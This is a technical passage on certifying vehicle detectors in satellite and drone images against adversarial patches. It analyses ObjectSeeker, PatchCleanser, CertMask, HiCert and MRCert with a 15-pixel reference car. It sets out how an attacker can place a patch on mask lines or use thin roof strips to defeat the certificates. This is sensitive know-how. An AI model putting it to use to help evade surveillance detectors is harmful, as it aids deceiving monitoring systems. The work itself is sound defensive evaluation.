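| 0.15 | 7.9 × 5.6 | 10 × 8 | 22% |
| 0.30 | 4.0 × 2.8 | 6 × 5 | 33% |

The patch covers 12% of the car in every row, but the margin stays about the same width in pixels as the car shrinks. At 0.60 m per pixel, the contaminated region would be 4 by 4 pixels and the car only 3 pixels wide.

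Every lens causes some blur. If it spreads the patch's light one pixel further on each side, the region at 0.30 m per pixel grows to 8 by 7 pixels, which is wider than the car.

Colour can spread further in satellite images. Many satellites record a sharp greyscale image and a coarser colour one, and pansharpening merges the two. The colour pixels of WorldView-3, the satellite behind xView, are about 1.24 m wide, four times the width of its greyscale pixels. The roof sheet can overlap two adjacent colour pixels, so even before interpolation it can tint a stretch eight pixels long in the sharpened image, which is more than half the length of the car.

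Misaligned bands have a similar effect, because the patch appears in a slightly different place in each band. *AVID* (2026), a collection of paired visible and infrared images of distant birds and drones, notes that a displacement that looks small in a 320 by 256 pixel frame can still be a substantial fraction of the target's size.

JPEG compression is the worst case for a strict proof. It processes brightness in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds each block's content as a whole, so changing one pixel can alter all 64. A patch that lies where four blocks meet can therefore alter an area of 16 by 16 pixels, which can contain the entire reference car. Many JPEG files also store colour at half resolution, so each colour block covers twice the width in the image.

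The proofs require identical pixels, so they don't allow for these changes, even though most are only a few grey levels and a detector may well ignore them. A certificate is supposed to guarantee the result without relying on what the detector will probably do. An operator can either avoid lossy compression before masking or state that the guarantee applies only to patches pasted into the file after compression.

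Only the steps before masking matter, because later resizing can't bring back a difference that the mask has hidden. This is a reason to mask early. *Small-Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images with End-to-End Edge-Enhanced GAN* describes shrinking COWC tiles fourfold with bicubic interpolation, which reduces a car's length from 24–48 pixels to 6–12. A defence that masked the shrunken tiles would have to allow for the spread caused by the shrinking, even though each car would span far fewer pixels.

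The known reach of each interpolation step bounds the margin. As a check, an evaluator can run the same scene through the whole process with different patch patterns, at many positions within a pixel, and count the pixels that change. This can show that a margin is too small but can't prove it is large enough.

Treating every contaminated pixel as fully under the attacker's control overstates what a printed patch can do. At 0.30 m per pixel, the camera averages the roof sheet's whole pattern into about a dozen pixels, and the margin receives only traces of it. Xiang and colleagues similarly ignore the limits of printing and lighting, and for that reason they call their certificates over-conservative against physical attacks.

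### When the scale is uncertain

The evaluator can measure the car in pixels from the image, but if the ground sample distance is uncertain, they don't know how many pixels a patch of a given size in metres would cover. The safe choice is to assume the smallest plausible ground sample distance, which gives the largest plausible patch in pixels.

Mundhenk and colleagues note that the approximate scale is usually available from camera and position data, or from a satellite's known position. Scale is harder to state for drone images taken at an angle. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated images, the camera flew at about 20 to 60 m and tilted by up to 70 degrees, so some vehicles were 180 m away. The ground sample distance ranged from 0.028 to 0.254 m per pixel. The same roof sheet would be 42 pixels long at the finest resolution and under 5 at the coarsest.

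An oblique view also flattens horizontal surfaces. At 70 degrees, a roof and any patch lying on it appear at about a third of their true depth. The conversion should still use the patch's full size unless the threat model excludes surfaces that face the camera more directly, such as a sloping window or a door, because an attacker could put the patch there instead.

Terrain can cause the more dangerous error, which is underestimating the patch's size in pixels. Suppose a drone with the same camera reports a height of 60 m above its take-off point, but the car stands on ground 15 m higher than that point. The true distance is 45 m, and the roof sheet is 19 pixels long instead of 14. Vehicle height has a similar but smaller effect. From 20 m up, a patch on a truck roof 3.5 m high appears 21% larger than one on the ground.

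If the altitude is unknown, the evaluator can estimate the scale from the vehicle's length. Shrestha and colleagues used the known length of the vehicle in the photograph to recover the camera's distance. The length of an unidentified car has to be guessed, and the cars in COWC range from 3.6 to 7.2 m. If a car 15 pixels long is 3.6 m long instead of 4.5 m, the ground sample distance is 0.24 m and the roof sheet is 5 pixels long instead of 4. The evaluator should therefore assume the shortest plausible vehicle.

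### Errors to look for in a stated threat model

- **A percentage without a scale.** "1% of the image" has no physical meaning without the image's size in pixels and its ground sample distance.
- **An ambiguous "resolution".** Hartnett and colleagues warn that the word can mean either the number of pixels in an image or the ground that each one covers. Knowing that a drone filmed in 1080p does not help to convert metres to pixels.
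- **The design's pixels mistaken for the image's.** Shrestha and colleagues' decal is a pattern of 256 by 256 cells, but at 0.056 m per pixel it spans only 36 image pixels. Du and colleagues' roof design is 200 by 160 pixels on the computer and would be about 4 by 3 in a satellite image.
- **Equal area in place of equal shape.** A square 3.3 pixels wide has the roof sheet's area but is too short to contain it.
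- **A size measured at the wrong stage.** If the operator enlarges each tile twofold before masking it, the 4-pixel patch becomes 8 pixels long, plus the spread from the enlargement.
- **One patch per image.** A 1,024-pixel tile at 0.30 m per pixel covers more than nine hectares. VisDrone images contain 40.7 labelled objects on average, and nothing stops an attacker with several vehicles from putting a patch on each.

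For the reference car, a usable statement might specify one rectangular patch of up to 1.189 by 0.841 m, at any angle. It would also specify images with 0.28 to 0.32 m per pixel that have been through one bilinear resampling and no lossy compression. The contaminated region then fits inside a square 8 pixels wide, or 10 if lens blur reaches one pixel further on each side. For comparison, the car is 15 pixels long and 6 wide.

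## Certifying a detector by masking image halves

A masking certificate for the reference car requires a mask that hides every contaminated pixel but leaves enough of the car for the detector to find. ObjectSeeker is the leading method of this kind for detectors. It and DetectorGuard were still the only certified defences in Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark. ObjectSeeker works fairly well for large objects in everyday photographs, but with its usual settings it can't certify a 15-pixel car against a patch on the roof. The spacing of its masks prevents this, so a better detector would hardly help.

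### How ObjectSeeker works

Xiang and colleagues built ObjectSeeker around an ordinary detector, which needs no retraining. The procedure for each image is:

1. Draw k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal ones. In an image W pixels wide, the vertical lines are W/(k + 1) pixels apart, rounded up.
2. Each line splits the image in two. Blank out one side and run the detector on the other, then swap. This gives 4k masked images, or 120 with the default k of 30. (Xiang and colleagues call the two sides "halves", though they are rarely equal.)
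3. Run the detector on the unmasked image too. Call the boxes from this run base boxes, and those from the masked images masked boxes.
4. Delete a masked box if any base box of the same class covers more than 60% of it. This fraction is the filtering threshold, τ.
5. Group the remaining masked boxes into clusters, merge each cluster into its union, and output the unions together with the base boxes.

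On a clean image, most masked boxes are deleted because the base boxes already account for them, so the output is close to that of the plain detector. With YOLOR as the detector, average precision fell from 94.3 to 92.9% on VOC, from 70.3 to 69.3% on COCO and from 93.2 to 92.9% on KITTI. When a patch hides an object, its base box disappears, so its masked boxes are not deleted and the object still appears in the output.

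The masks don't depend on the patch's size or shape, because any line that misses the patch leaves the whole patch on one side. The disadvantage is that each mask hides much more than the patch.

Masked boxes also have to pass a higher confidence threshold than base boxes, which reduces false detections. For YOLOR on VOC, the threshold for masked boxes was never below 0.8, and it was 0.9 when the threshold for base boxes was 0.5. Xiang and colleagues found that a lower threshold for masked boxes raised certified recall but reduced precision on clean images.

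### The certificate and its proof

To certify an object, the evaluator takes the clean image and goes through every patch position that the threat model allows. For each position, the evaluator considers only the masks that cover the whole patch and looks for a masked box bₘ that satisfies

*(τ × |bₘ| − |bₘ outside b|) / |b| > T*

where b is the hand-drawn box, the vertical bars stand for area, and T is the required IoA. The object is certified if such a box exists for every patch position.

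The proof starts from the fact that the attacker can't prevent bₘ from appearing, because the mask hides the whole patch.

But the attacker can still influence the base boxes and could try to create one that deletes bₘ. That base box must cover more than τ × |bₘ| pixels of bₘ. At most |bₘ outside b| of those pixels can lie off the object, so more than τ × |bₘ| − |bₘ outside b| lie on it. Dividing this bound by |b| gives the left side of the condition, so any base box that deletes bₘ must itself overlap the object by more than T.

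If no base box deletes bₘ, bₘ joins a cluster. Merging boxes into a union can only add area, so the overlap with the object doesn't shrink. In either case, the output contains a box of the right class with an IoA above T.

Suppose a mask leaves 5 of the reference car's 15 columns visible, and the detector draws a box of exactly 5 by 6 pixels around them. The left side is then 0.6 × 30 / 90 = 0.2, so the final output is certain to include a "car" box that covers at least a fifth of the car.

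The left side can never exceed τ, even if the detector draws a perfect box, so with τ at 0.6, no object can be certified for a T of 0.6 or more. A higher τ would raise this limit but leave more duplicate boxes on clean images.

When T is 0, the condition simplifies to requiring that more than 40% of the masked box lies on the object. Small fragments can fail this when the box is off by only a few pixels. If the visible part of the car is 4 by 6 pixels, and the detector's box is the right size but sits two pixels too far beyond the end of the car and two pixels too far to the side, only 8 of its 24 pixels (a third) are on the car, so the box can't support a certificate. The same shift of a full 15 by 6 pixel box leaves 58% of it on the car, which is enough.

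### Results on ground-level photographs

The table gives Xiang and colleagues' certified recalls with YOLOR against the usual 1% patch. T is 0, and ordinary recall is 0.8 on VOC and KITTI and 0.6 on COCO. DetectorGuard can't certify an object's class, so the fair comparison is with the version of ObjectSeeker that ignores classes.

| Dataset | Patch location | ObjectSeeker, class certified | ObjectSeeker, class ignored | DetectorGuard |
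|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | far | 58.9% | 61.9% | 32.7% |
| VOC | close | 46.7% | 49.8% | 25.1% |
| VOC | over | 18.0% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| COCO | far | 41.5% | 44.6% | 13.7% |
| COCO | close | 28.8% | 31.8% | 8.0% |
| COCO | over | 15.5% | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| KITTI | far | 82.3% | 82.6% | 24.2% |
| KITTI | close | 48.9% | 49.0% | 8.3% |
| KITTI | over | 10.3% | 10.3% | 0.7% |

Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard runs a classifier alongside an ordinary detector. The classifier processes the image in overlapping windows of 33 by 33 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart, so a patch can affect only a limited number of them. The system combines the windows into a map of where objects are likely to be. It sets negative evidence to zero, so the most a patch can do to hide an object is erase the evidence from the windows it touches. If the map contains a cluster that no box from the ordinary detector covers,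 the system raises an alarm. To certify an object, the evaluator erases the evidence from every window the patch could touch and checks that a cluster remains inside the object's box. The windows are too large for the reference car. At most 30 of them contain any part of the car, and a patch 4 pixels wide can touch as many as 25. The system also raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean VOC images with YOLOR in Xiang and colleagues' comparison.

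The relevant results for a patch on a car's roof are the over-patch ones. ObjectSeeker certified only 18.0% of objects on VOC, 15.5% on COCO and 10.3% on KITTI. A second detector, built on the Swin Transformer, certified more objects on VOC (22.5%) but fewer on COCO (11.7%).

These objects are also far larger than cars in satellite images. When Xiang and colleagues grouped VOC objects by size, larger objects tended to have higher certified recall, and size mattered most for over-patches. Their smallest group contains objects that fill up to 5% of the image. The reference car fills 0.009% of a 1,024-pixel tile, almost 600 times less than that limit. Xiang and Mittal similarly found that DetectorGuard did better on VOC classes with larger objects.

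### What T = 0 concedes

On KITTI, ObjectSeeker certified 82.3% of objects against far-patches, although the detector's ordinary recall was 80%. This is possible because a box that merely touches the object satisfies the certificate but not the usual IoU test, so some certified objects would normally count as missed.

Certified recall is much lower when the certificate has to guarantee more of the object. On VOC, averaged over all values of T, it was about 34.5% for far-patches, 25.7% for close-patches and 4.35% for over-patches. The far-patch figure fell from 58.9%, about the drop that the limit at τ would produce by itself. Over-patches lost three quarters of their certified recall because a patch in the middle of an object often leaves only a fragment to detect.

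Xiang and colleagues also point out that any defence that only raises alarms can be made to satisfy the IoA definition if, instead of raising an alarm, it outputs a box covering the whole image for every class. The IoA guarantee is therefore formally no stronger than that of an alarm-only defence, although ObjectSeeker's boxes are usually more useful in practice.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. If a patch makes the detector draw one "car" box around an entire tile, that box deletes every masked car box, yet all the cars' certificates still hold. T = 0 therefore seems too lenient for counting cars in a car park, where one base box can count for several neighbouring cars, although Xiang and colleagues suggest it could be good enough for counting objects.

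### Why the reference car gets no over-patch certificate

With k at 30, the lines divide a 1,024-pixel tile into cells of 34 by 34 pixels, with narrower ones at the far edges. The reference car measures only 15 by 6 pixels.

If a patch lies on the car, a mask is useful only if it covers the whole patch and leaves part of the car visible, so its edge has to cross the car without crossing the patch. If the edge runs beside the car, the mask that covers the patch also covers the whole car.

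Since the car is smaller than the spacing in both directions, at most one vertical and one horizontal line can cross it. If both do, the attacker puts the patch where they meet, so both lines cross the patch. If only one line crosses the car, the attacker puts the patch on that line. If no line crosses the car, the attacker can put the patch anywhere on it.

A patch of two by two pixels, which is 0.6 m on a side at 0.30 m per pixel, is enough to straddle both lines. Reducing the patch size in the threat model therefore doesn't help much.

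The one remaining exception is that the detector might infer the car from its surroundings, such as a shadow or a gap in a row of parked cars, and draw a box over the masked area. More than 40% of that box would have to lie on a car that the detector can't see. An operator who obtained certificates this way should worry that the detector might also report cars in empty parking spaces.

The benchmark results barely show this problem. Xiang and colleagues found that increasing k beyond 30 brought almost no gain on VOC, so they chose 30 to save computation. In VOC, 90% of objects fill more than 1% of the image. At k = 30, a square object that fills 1% is about three line spacings wide, while the reference car is less than half a spacing long.

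### How close the lines would have to be

Suppose the car is L pixels long, the patch covers w of them, and the detector needs to see v pixels at one end of the car. The worst place for the patch is the middle, where it leaves (L − w)/2 pixels free at each end. A useful line has to fall within one of these free ends, at least v pixels from the tip. A sufficient spacing is therefore

*(L − w)/2 − v.*

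For the reference car and a 4-pixel patch, this is 5.5 − v. A spacing of 5 pixels requires 204 lines per axis and 816 masked passes instead of 120, but by this rule it guarantees only half a pixel of visible car.

The rule is cautious because it considers only one end of the car, and lines that fall badly there may fall better at the other end. Checking every alignment of car, patch and lines shows that a spacing of 5 leaves at least 3 pixels of the car's length visible.

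A patch with a contaminated width of 6 pixels leaves 4.5 pixels at each end. The rule then requires a spacing of at most 4 pixels, which means 255 lines per axis and 1,020 passes, and again guarantees only half a pixel. The next table gives the exact minimum for contaminated widths of 4, 6 and 8 pixels, assuming a car aligned with the image's edges and a tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Line spacing | Lines per axis | Masked passes | Visible length, 4-pixel patch | 6-pixel patch | 8-pixel patch |
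|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 30 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 146 | 584 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 204 | 816 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 255 | 1,020 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 341 | 1,364 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 511 | 2,044 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 4,092 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Placing lines closer together adds masks but doesn't always strengthen the guarantee. For a 6-pixel patch, a spacing of 4 is worse than 5 because two lines can fall inside the patch instead of one. An evaluator should check the spacing against the exact contaminated width.

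At spacings of 8 to 13 pixels, two lines cross some cars but not others, so whether a car can get a certificate depends partly on its position in the tile. Moving the tile by a few pixels would change which cars can get one.

Lines across the car's 6-pixel width don't help much, because even with a line between every pair of adjacent pixels, a 4-pixel patch in the middle leaves only a one-pixel strip on each side.

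The guarantee depends on the patch's extent in the direction the lines divide, rather than on its area. On VOC, changing a patch's shape from a square to a long strip of the same area made little difference, with over-patch certified recall between 16.8 and 21.3%, but on a small car the change can be decisive. If an attacker laid one of Du and colleagues' ground strips (3.2 by 0.2 m) along the centre of the roof, it could touch 12 of the car's 15 columns and 2 of its 6 rows. The defence could then guarantee no more than a two-pixel strip of visible car, whichever set of lines it used.

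### How much of the car the detector needs to see

Whether these certificates are achievable depends on v, which neither Xiang and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues measured for small vehicles. An operator can measure it by gradually masking cars from each end in clean images and recording when the detector stops finding them at the threshold for masked boxes.

Three pixels of the car's length, or 0.9 m of bonnet or boot, seem unlikely to be enough. The detector would have to recognise a car from 18 pixels in total, with a confidence of perhaps 0.8.

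If the detector needs 5 visible pixels, a third of the car's length, a 4-pixel patch requires lines 3 pixels apart and 1,364 masked passes. A contaminated width of 6 requires a line between every pair of adjacent pixels and 4,092 passes. No number of lines is enough for a contaminated width of 8, which the roof sheet requires if it can lie at any angle. If the detector needs half of the car to be visible, this method can't provide an over-patch certificate for any of the three widths.

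Finer images give the detector a much better chance. At 0.075 m per pixel, the reference car is 60 pixels long and the roof sheet's contaminated width is 18 pixels. A spacing of 17 pixels requires 60 lines per axis and 240 passes, and leaves at least 13 pixels of the car's length visible. That is about 1 m on the ground, nearly the same as the 3 pixels at 0.30 m per pixel, but the visible part now contains 312 pixels instead of 18. The default spacing of 34 pixels still guarantees nothing at this resolution.

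### The cost of more masks

In their 2023 survey of certified defences, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues describe computation as a major limitation, because the best-performing methods need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. A defence with 816 masked passes would be far above that range.

Xiang and colleagues timed ObjectSeeker with k at 10 on images 1,280 pixels wide. It took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor and 117 on eight. The single-processor time works out to about 19 milliseconds per pass. At that speed, 816 passes would take about 15 seconds for each of the many tiles in a satellite scene.

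More passes also create more chances for a false detection to reach the output. On VOC this lowered average precision by less than half a percentage point as k increased, but Xiang and colleagues did not test aerial images.

To protect against two patches, Xiang and colleagues combined the masks in pairs, so that one could cover each patch. This greatly increases the computation, so they used only 40 masks. Against two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image, certified recall on 200 VOC images was 51.7% for far-patches, 24.6% for close-patches and 5.1% for over-patches. They checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch positions, so these figures are estimates rather than certificates. For the reference car, 816 masks would give about 333,000 pairs.

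According to Zheng and colleagues, ObjectSeeker needs more computation as the number of patches grows because it enumerates possible patch positions. It does this only during certification, but the deployed defence must still run every combination of masks.

### Patches farther from the car

A patch far from the car is much easier to handle, because a line only has to pass between them. The mask then covers the patch and leaves the whole car visible, so the geometry works for a car of any size in pixels. Patch size hardly matters either. On VOC, certified recall against far-patches and close-patches barely changed when Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1 to 10% of the image.

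In a 1,024-pixel tile, a far-patch is more than 102 pixels from the car along each axis. Ten lines per axis are 94 pixels apart, so at least one always falls between the patch and the car, and 40 masked passes are enough. The VOC results are consistent with this. Xiang and colleagues report a certified recall of 58.8% with k = 10, presumably for far-patches, and 58.9% for far-patches with k = 30.

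The detector limits these certificates because it must still find a complete but tiny car in a partly blank image, with confidence above the higher threshold. When Xiang and colleagues shrank VOC images from 1,280 to 640 pixels, certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but at 320 pixels it dropped to 41.2%. Shrinking an image doesn't change the relative positions of the lines, patch and objects, so the loss probably came from the detector's difficulty with smaller objects. Masking can also remove surroundings that help the detector recognise a car.

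The larger gap between the patch and the car also allows a stronger guarantee. Xiang and colleagues designed a variant of ObjectSeeker that certifies an IoU above 0.5 against far-patches, and with YOLOR it certified 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO. Its filtering step deletes a masked box only if that box has an IoU above 0.8 with a base box. The proof must assume the worst such base box, so even a slight error in the detector's box can prevent certification of a small target. If the detector's box for the reference car is the right size but one pixel off both horizontally and vertically, its IoU with the hand-drawn box is 0.64, which counts as correct. But the variant can guarantee an IoU of only 0.47 in the final output, so it can't certify the car at 0.5.

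Certificates that cover only patches far from the car also leave out many of the places an attacker would choose. The line spacing matters again when the patch is on the ground right next to the car.

With the default spacing of 34 pixels, about half of all cars in random positions lie entirely inside one cell. No mask can hide a patch on the ground in the same cell without also hiding the car, because no line passes between them. Reducing the spacing to 5 pixels largely solves the problem for a patch touching the front or back of the car, since the nearest clear line hides at most 4 of the car's 15 columns. A patch touching the middle of the car's side is harder to handle. The nearest clear horizontal line can hide 4 of the car's 6 rows, and the vertical lines may leave only 3 columns visible at one end. Even with 816 masked passes, a patch that covers none of the car can leave the detector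 with only a two-pixel-wide strip of it.

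## Certifying a cropped target with sized masks or voting

An evaluator who fixes the maximum patch size in advance can use masks much smaller than ObjectSeeker's half-image masks. Most methods of this kind protect image classifiers, not detectors. To apply one to an overhead scene, the operator cuts out a small crop, for example 20 by 20 pixels, and has a classifier decide whether it contains a car.

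Cropping also removes most of the patch positions an attacker could use, because a patch entirely outside the crop can't affect the label. If a patch straddles the crop's edge, only a smaller rectangle of it appears inside, and masks sized for the full patch also cover that rectangle.

### Where the crops come from

The weak point of this design is the step that selects the crops. If an ordinary detector proposes them, a patch that hides a car from the detector also keeps the car out of every crop, so the classifier never receives it. The classifier's certificate still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the system finds the car.

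The crops therefore have to come from a source the patch can't influence. Published classifier certificates take the input image as given, so the choice of source has to be justified by geometry and argument instead of test results.

An exhaustive grid of overlapping crops needs no outside information. For a 20-pixel crop to contain the whole of a 15-pixel car, neighbouring crops can start at most 6 pixels apart. A 1,024-pixel tile then needs 169 positions along each axis, or 28,561 crops. (A car at an angle to the grid can span slightly more than 16 pixels, which requires a closer grid or a larger crop.) Even a classifier that reports a car in only one of every thousand empty crops would produce nearly 30 false cars per tile without any attack.

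Maps greatly reduce the number of crops needed. A car park with 200 marked bays needs about 200 crops, and the operator can fix their positions before taking the image. But if the image is misaligned with the map by 2 m, each bay shifts by almost 7 pixels at 0.30 m per pixel, so the operator has to enlarge the crops or use several per bay. Cars on verges or in fields never get a crop, and an attacker who knows this can park there. The denominator of certified recall should still include these cars.

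Another sensor, such as radar or a thermal camera, could find cars away from mapped places. There is no obvious reason why a pattern optimised against a colour camera would fool radar. But a sheet on the roof changes what a thermal camera records, and an attacker who knows about the extra sensor can try to defeat it too. The resulting guarantee holds only for cars the sensor finds. If the sensor finds 90% of the cars and the classifier's certificate holds for half of those, certified recall is 45%, provided the patch does not affect the sensor.

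Only the grid supports a claim about every car in the tile. An operator can add a detector's crops to those from a grid or map to raise ordinary recall, but the detector's crops can't count towards certified recall.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds

One mask in the set is sure to cover the patch, but the defence doesn't know which one, and the attacker may control the labels under all the others. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, settle this with a second round of masking:

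1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the result. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label. Keep it in place and add every mask in the set to it, one at a time.
3. If the minority label survives all of these additions, return it. Otherwise discard it.
4. If no minority label survives, return the majority label.

To certify a clean image, the evaluator checks that the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. The proof uses the mask that covers the patch.

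Since M alone gives the right label, the first-round predictions can't all agree on a wrong one. If a wrong label is in the minority, its mask leaves some of the patch visible, but adding M hides the rest. The classifier then sees a clean image under two masks and gives the right label, so the defence discards the wrong one. If the right label is in the minority, M is among the masks that gave it. Adding any second mask to M also leaves a clean image under two masks, so the classifier gives the right label each time and the defence returns it.

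The masks must be wider than the patch unless one is placed at every possible position. If neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart, each mask must be at least *p + s − 1* pixels wide to guarantee that one of them covers a patch *p* pixels wide. Using fewer masks means spacing them further apart, which requires larger masks.

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 6 masks per axis (36 in total). On ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier, they certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the undefended classifier. Against a patch 64 pixels wide, they certified 46.1% of images.

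They also certified 89.1% of images in CIFAR-10, whose 32-pixel images they enlarged to 224 pixels, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. At their original size, these images are closer to a crop around a car. But a 4-pixel patch covers 4% of a 20-pixel crop and up to 18% of the reference car. CIFAR-10 also has no class for images without an object, whereas "no car" is the natural answer when masks hide most of a car in an overhead crop.

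Training the classifier on masked crops could help, as it did for traffic signs in Saxena and colleagues' work, but not once the masks hide the whole car, because the crop may then look exactly like a masked piece of road.

### The reference car under two masks

For a 20-pixel crop and a 4-pixel patch, 3 masks per axis are spaced 6 pixels apart and are each 9 pixels wide, starting at pixels 0, 6 and 11. The masks at 0 and 6 together cover pixels 0 to 14, so they can hide the full 15-pixel length of a car that lies there. A car in the middle of the crop has 2 pixels of its length left visible in the worst case, but a 6-pixel grid doesn't guarantee that the car will be in the middle.

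More masks per axis allow smaller masks. The table gives the worst case over all positions of the car in the crop, for a car aligned with the image's edges.

| Masks per axis | Mask width | Masks in total | Pairs to check | Car length left clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 pixels | 9 | 45 | 0 pixels |
| 6 | 6 pixels | 36 | 666 | 3 pixels |
| 9 | 5 pixels | 81 | 3,321 | 5 pixels |
| 17 | 4 pixels | 289 | 41,905 | 7 pixels |

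With 17 masks per axis, there is a mask at every position, and each is exactly as wide as the patch. Two masks hide at most 8 pixels of the car's length and, because they are narrower than the car, leave at least 58 of its 90 pixels visible. But the 7 pixels of length that neither mask touches can be split into three pieces, none longer than 3 pixels.

Each crop requires 289 masked passes, even when no patch is present. The 28,561 crops of the grid therefore require about 8.3 million classifications per tile. With 20-pixel inputs, the classifier processes as many pixels as in about 3,150 passes over the full tile, almost four times as many as 816 half-image masks would require. Enlarging each crop to 224 pixels multiplies the number of pixels by 125.

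The contaminated width matters more here than it did for half-image masks, because two masks each hide at least that width. With a contaminated width of 6 pixels and a mask at every position, the worst pair leaves 3 pixels of the car's length visible. If the roof sheet can lie at any angle, the contaminated width is 8 pixels, and two masks can hide the whole car. No set of masks can avoid this, because every mask must be at least as large as the region it has to cover.

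Long, thin patches are easier to certify against. One of Du and colleagues' strips, laid along the roof, touches 12 by 2 pixels. Two masks of that shape hide at most 48 of the car's 90 pixels, leaving at least 42 visible, while half-image masks could guarantee only a two-pixel strip of visible car.

However, the evaluator has to know the patch's shape in advance. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes to cover every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image. They certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 68.2% for a square patch alone. Two patches are even harder to certify against, because the classifier has to be right under every combination of four masks.

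### CertMask's single round

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, a paper from November of that year, try to do without the second round. Their coverage theorem concerns the patch's centre. A mask that runs from x to x + M fully covers a patch of width 2r if and only if the centre C of the patch satisfies

*x + r ≤ C ≤ x + M − r.*

Each mask therefore handles an interval of length M − 2r, and covering a line of length L requires at least L/(M − 2r) masks, rounded up. The same argument applies to each axis of an image. The defence can pack these intervals more densely to ensure that at least k masks cover the patch wherever it lies.

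CertMask then classifies the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label, assuming it came from the k masks that cover the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

Lyu and colleagues report certifying 75.5% of ImageNet images, at 224 by 224 pixels, against a patch covering 2% of the image. This is 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser. On CIFAR-10, they report certifying 96.4% of images against a patch covering 2.4%.

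CertMask's percentages shouldn't count as certified recall without a proof that its voting rule returns the right label. The paper's four theorems are all about coverage, and none proves this. The rule also appears to fail against a simple attack that a certificate has to rule out. Suppose there are 100 masks, k is 6, and the 6 masks that cover the patch vote "car". The attacker makes 93 of the others vote "no car" and leaves one voting "car". Now "car" has 7 votes, no label has exactly 6, and the majority label is "no car".

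Using a single round also saves less computation than it might seem to. For a 2% patch, which is 32 pixels wide, the tests used 48-pixel masks and six-fold coverage. The paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for this setup, whereas PatchCleanser needs only 36 when its first-round predictions agree.

### HiCert's alerts

A defence that only has to detect an attack, not recover the correct label, can hide less of the car because it needs only one mask at a time. The simplest version classifies the image under each mask and raises an alert if any label differs from the unmasked image's label. If every masked version of the clean image gets the right label, the defence will detect any patch that causes a misclassification, because the mask that covers the patch will restore the right label, which differs from the unmasked image's wrong one.

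*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* introduced HiCert in December 2025. HiCert also certifies images even if some masked versions get a wrong label, provided the classifier's confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold τ. The deployed system raises an alert if the label of any masked version differs from the unmasked image's label, or matches it with confidence below τ.

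Suppose a patch produces a wrong label. Applying the mask that covers the patch gives the same result as applying that mask to the clean image. An alert follows whether that result is the right label, which disagrees with the one the patch produced, or a wrong label with low confidence.

The table shows the paper's ImageNet results for a patch 32 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 82.5%. The certified share counts only images that the classifier labels correctly.

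| Rule | Certified share | Alerts on correctly labelled clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the certified share is within 0.1 points of ordinary accuracy, but the system raises an alert on five out of every six clean images it labels correctly. At a threshold of 1, it would alert on and certify everything. A certified share for attack detection is therefore meaningless without the false alert rate, especially in scenes with many vehicles.

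When a classifier chooses between "car" and "no car", its preferred label always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so HiCert adds nothing to simple agreement unless τ is higher than 0.5. The classifier also has to be more confident about an empty road than about a road where a mask hides part of a car. Otherwise, any threshold high enough to protect the car will also cause alerts on empty roads.

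### MRCert's certificate after deployment

MRCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026, can certify a crop that already contains a patch. It needs more masks because the proof has to cover every image that differs from the received one by a single patch, including images with two patches if the received image already has one.

MRCert first checks whether the unmasked image's label stays the same under every pair of masks. If it does, MRCert returns that label, and certifies it if it also stays the same under every set of three. If any pair changes the label, MRCert looks for a mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added, which suggests that this mask covers a patch. It returns that label, and certifies it if it also stays the same when any three more masks are added, for four in total.

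Zhou and colleagues tested this on 224-by-224-pixel images. With a 16-pixel patch, 57.8% of clean ImageNet images kept the right label under every combination of three masks, and 38.7% did so under every combination of four. Keeping the right label under every combination of four guarantees that MRCert will also certify any patched version of the image. With a 32-pixel patch, these shares were 39.5% and 15.6%. In an actual attack with 32-pixel patches, MRCert recovered and certified the right label for 24.8% of the ImageNet images on which the attack had fooled the undefended classifier.

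The baseline in these tests was PatchCURE, which certified 63.5% and 53.4% of the clean images but can't certify any successfully attacked one. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) designed it to reduce the computation in PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking. It runs the network's first layers only once, and each of their outputs depends on a small area of the image. It then masks those outputs instead of the image.

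The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended classifier. But if there is one output per pixel and each output depends on an area r pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide can affect up to p + r − 1 neighbouring outputs. With areas 17 pixels wide, a 4-pixel patch can affect up to 20 outputs, the full width of the crop.

A certificate from MRCert means that the label is the one the clean image would have received, but that label can still be wrong. If the classifier misses a car in the clean crop, MRCert may certify "no car". But if the system would find the car in the clean crop, no single patch within the stated size can produce a certified "no car". This is useful for someone checking mapped parking bays, because a certified "no car" is stronger evidence that a bay is empty than the absence of a detection.

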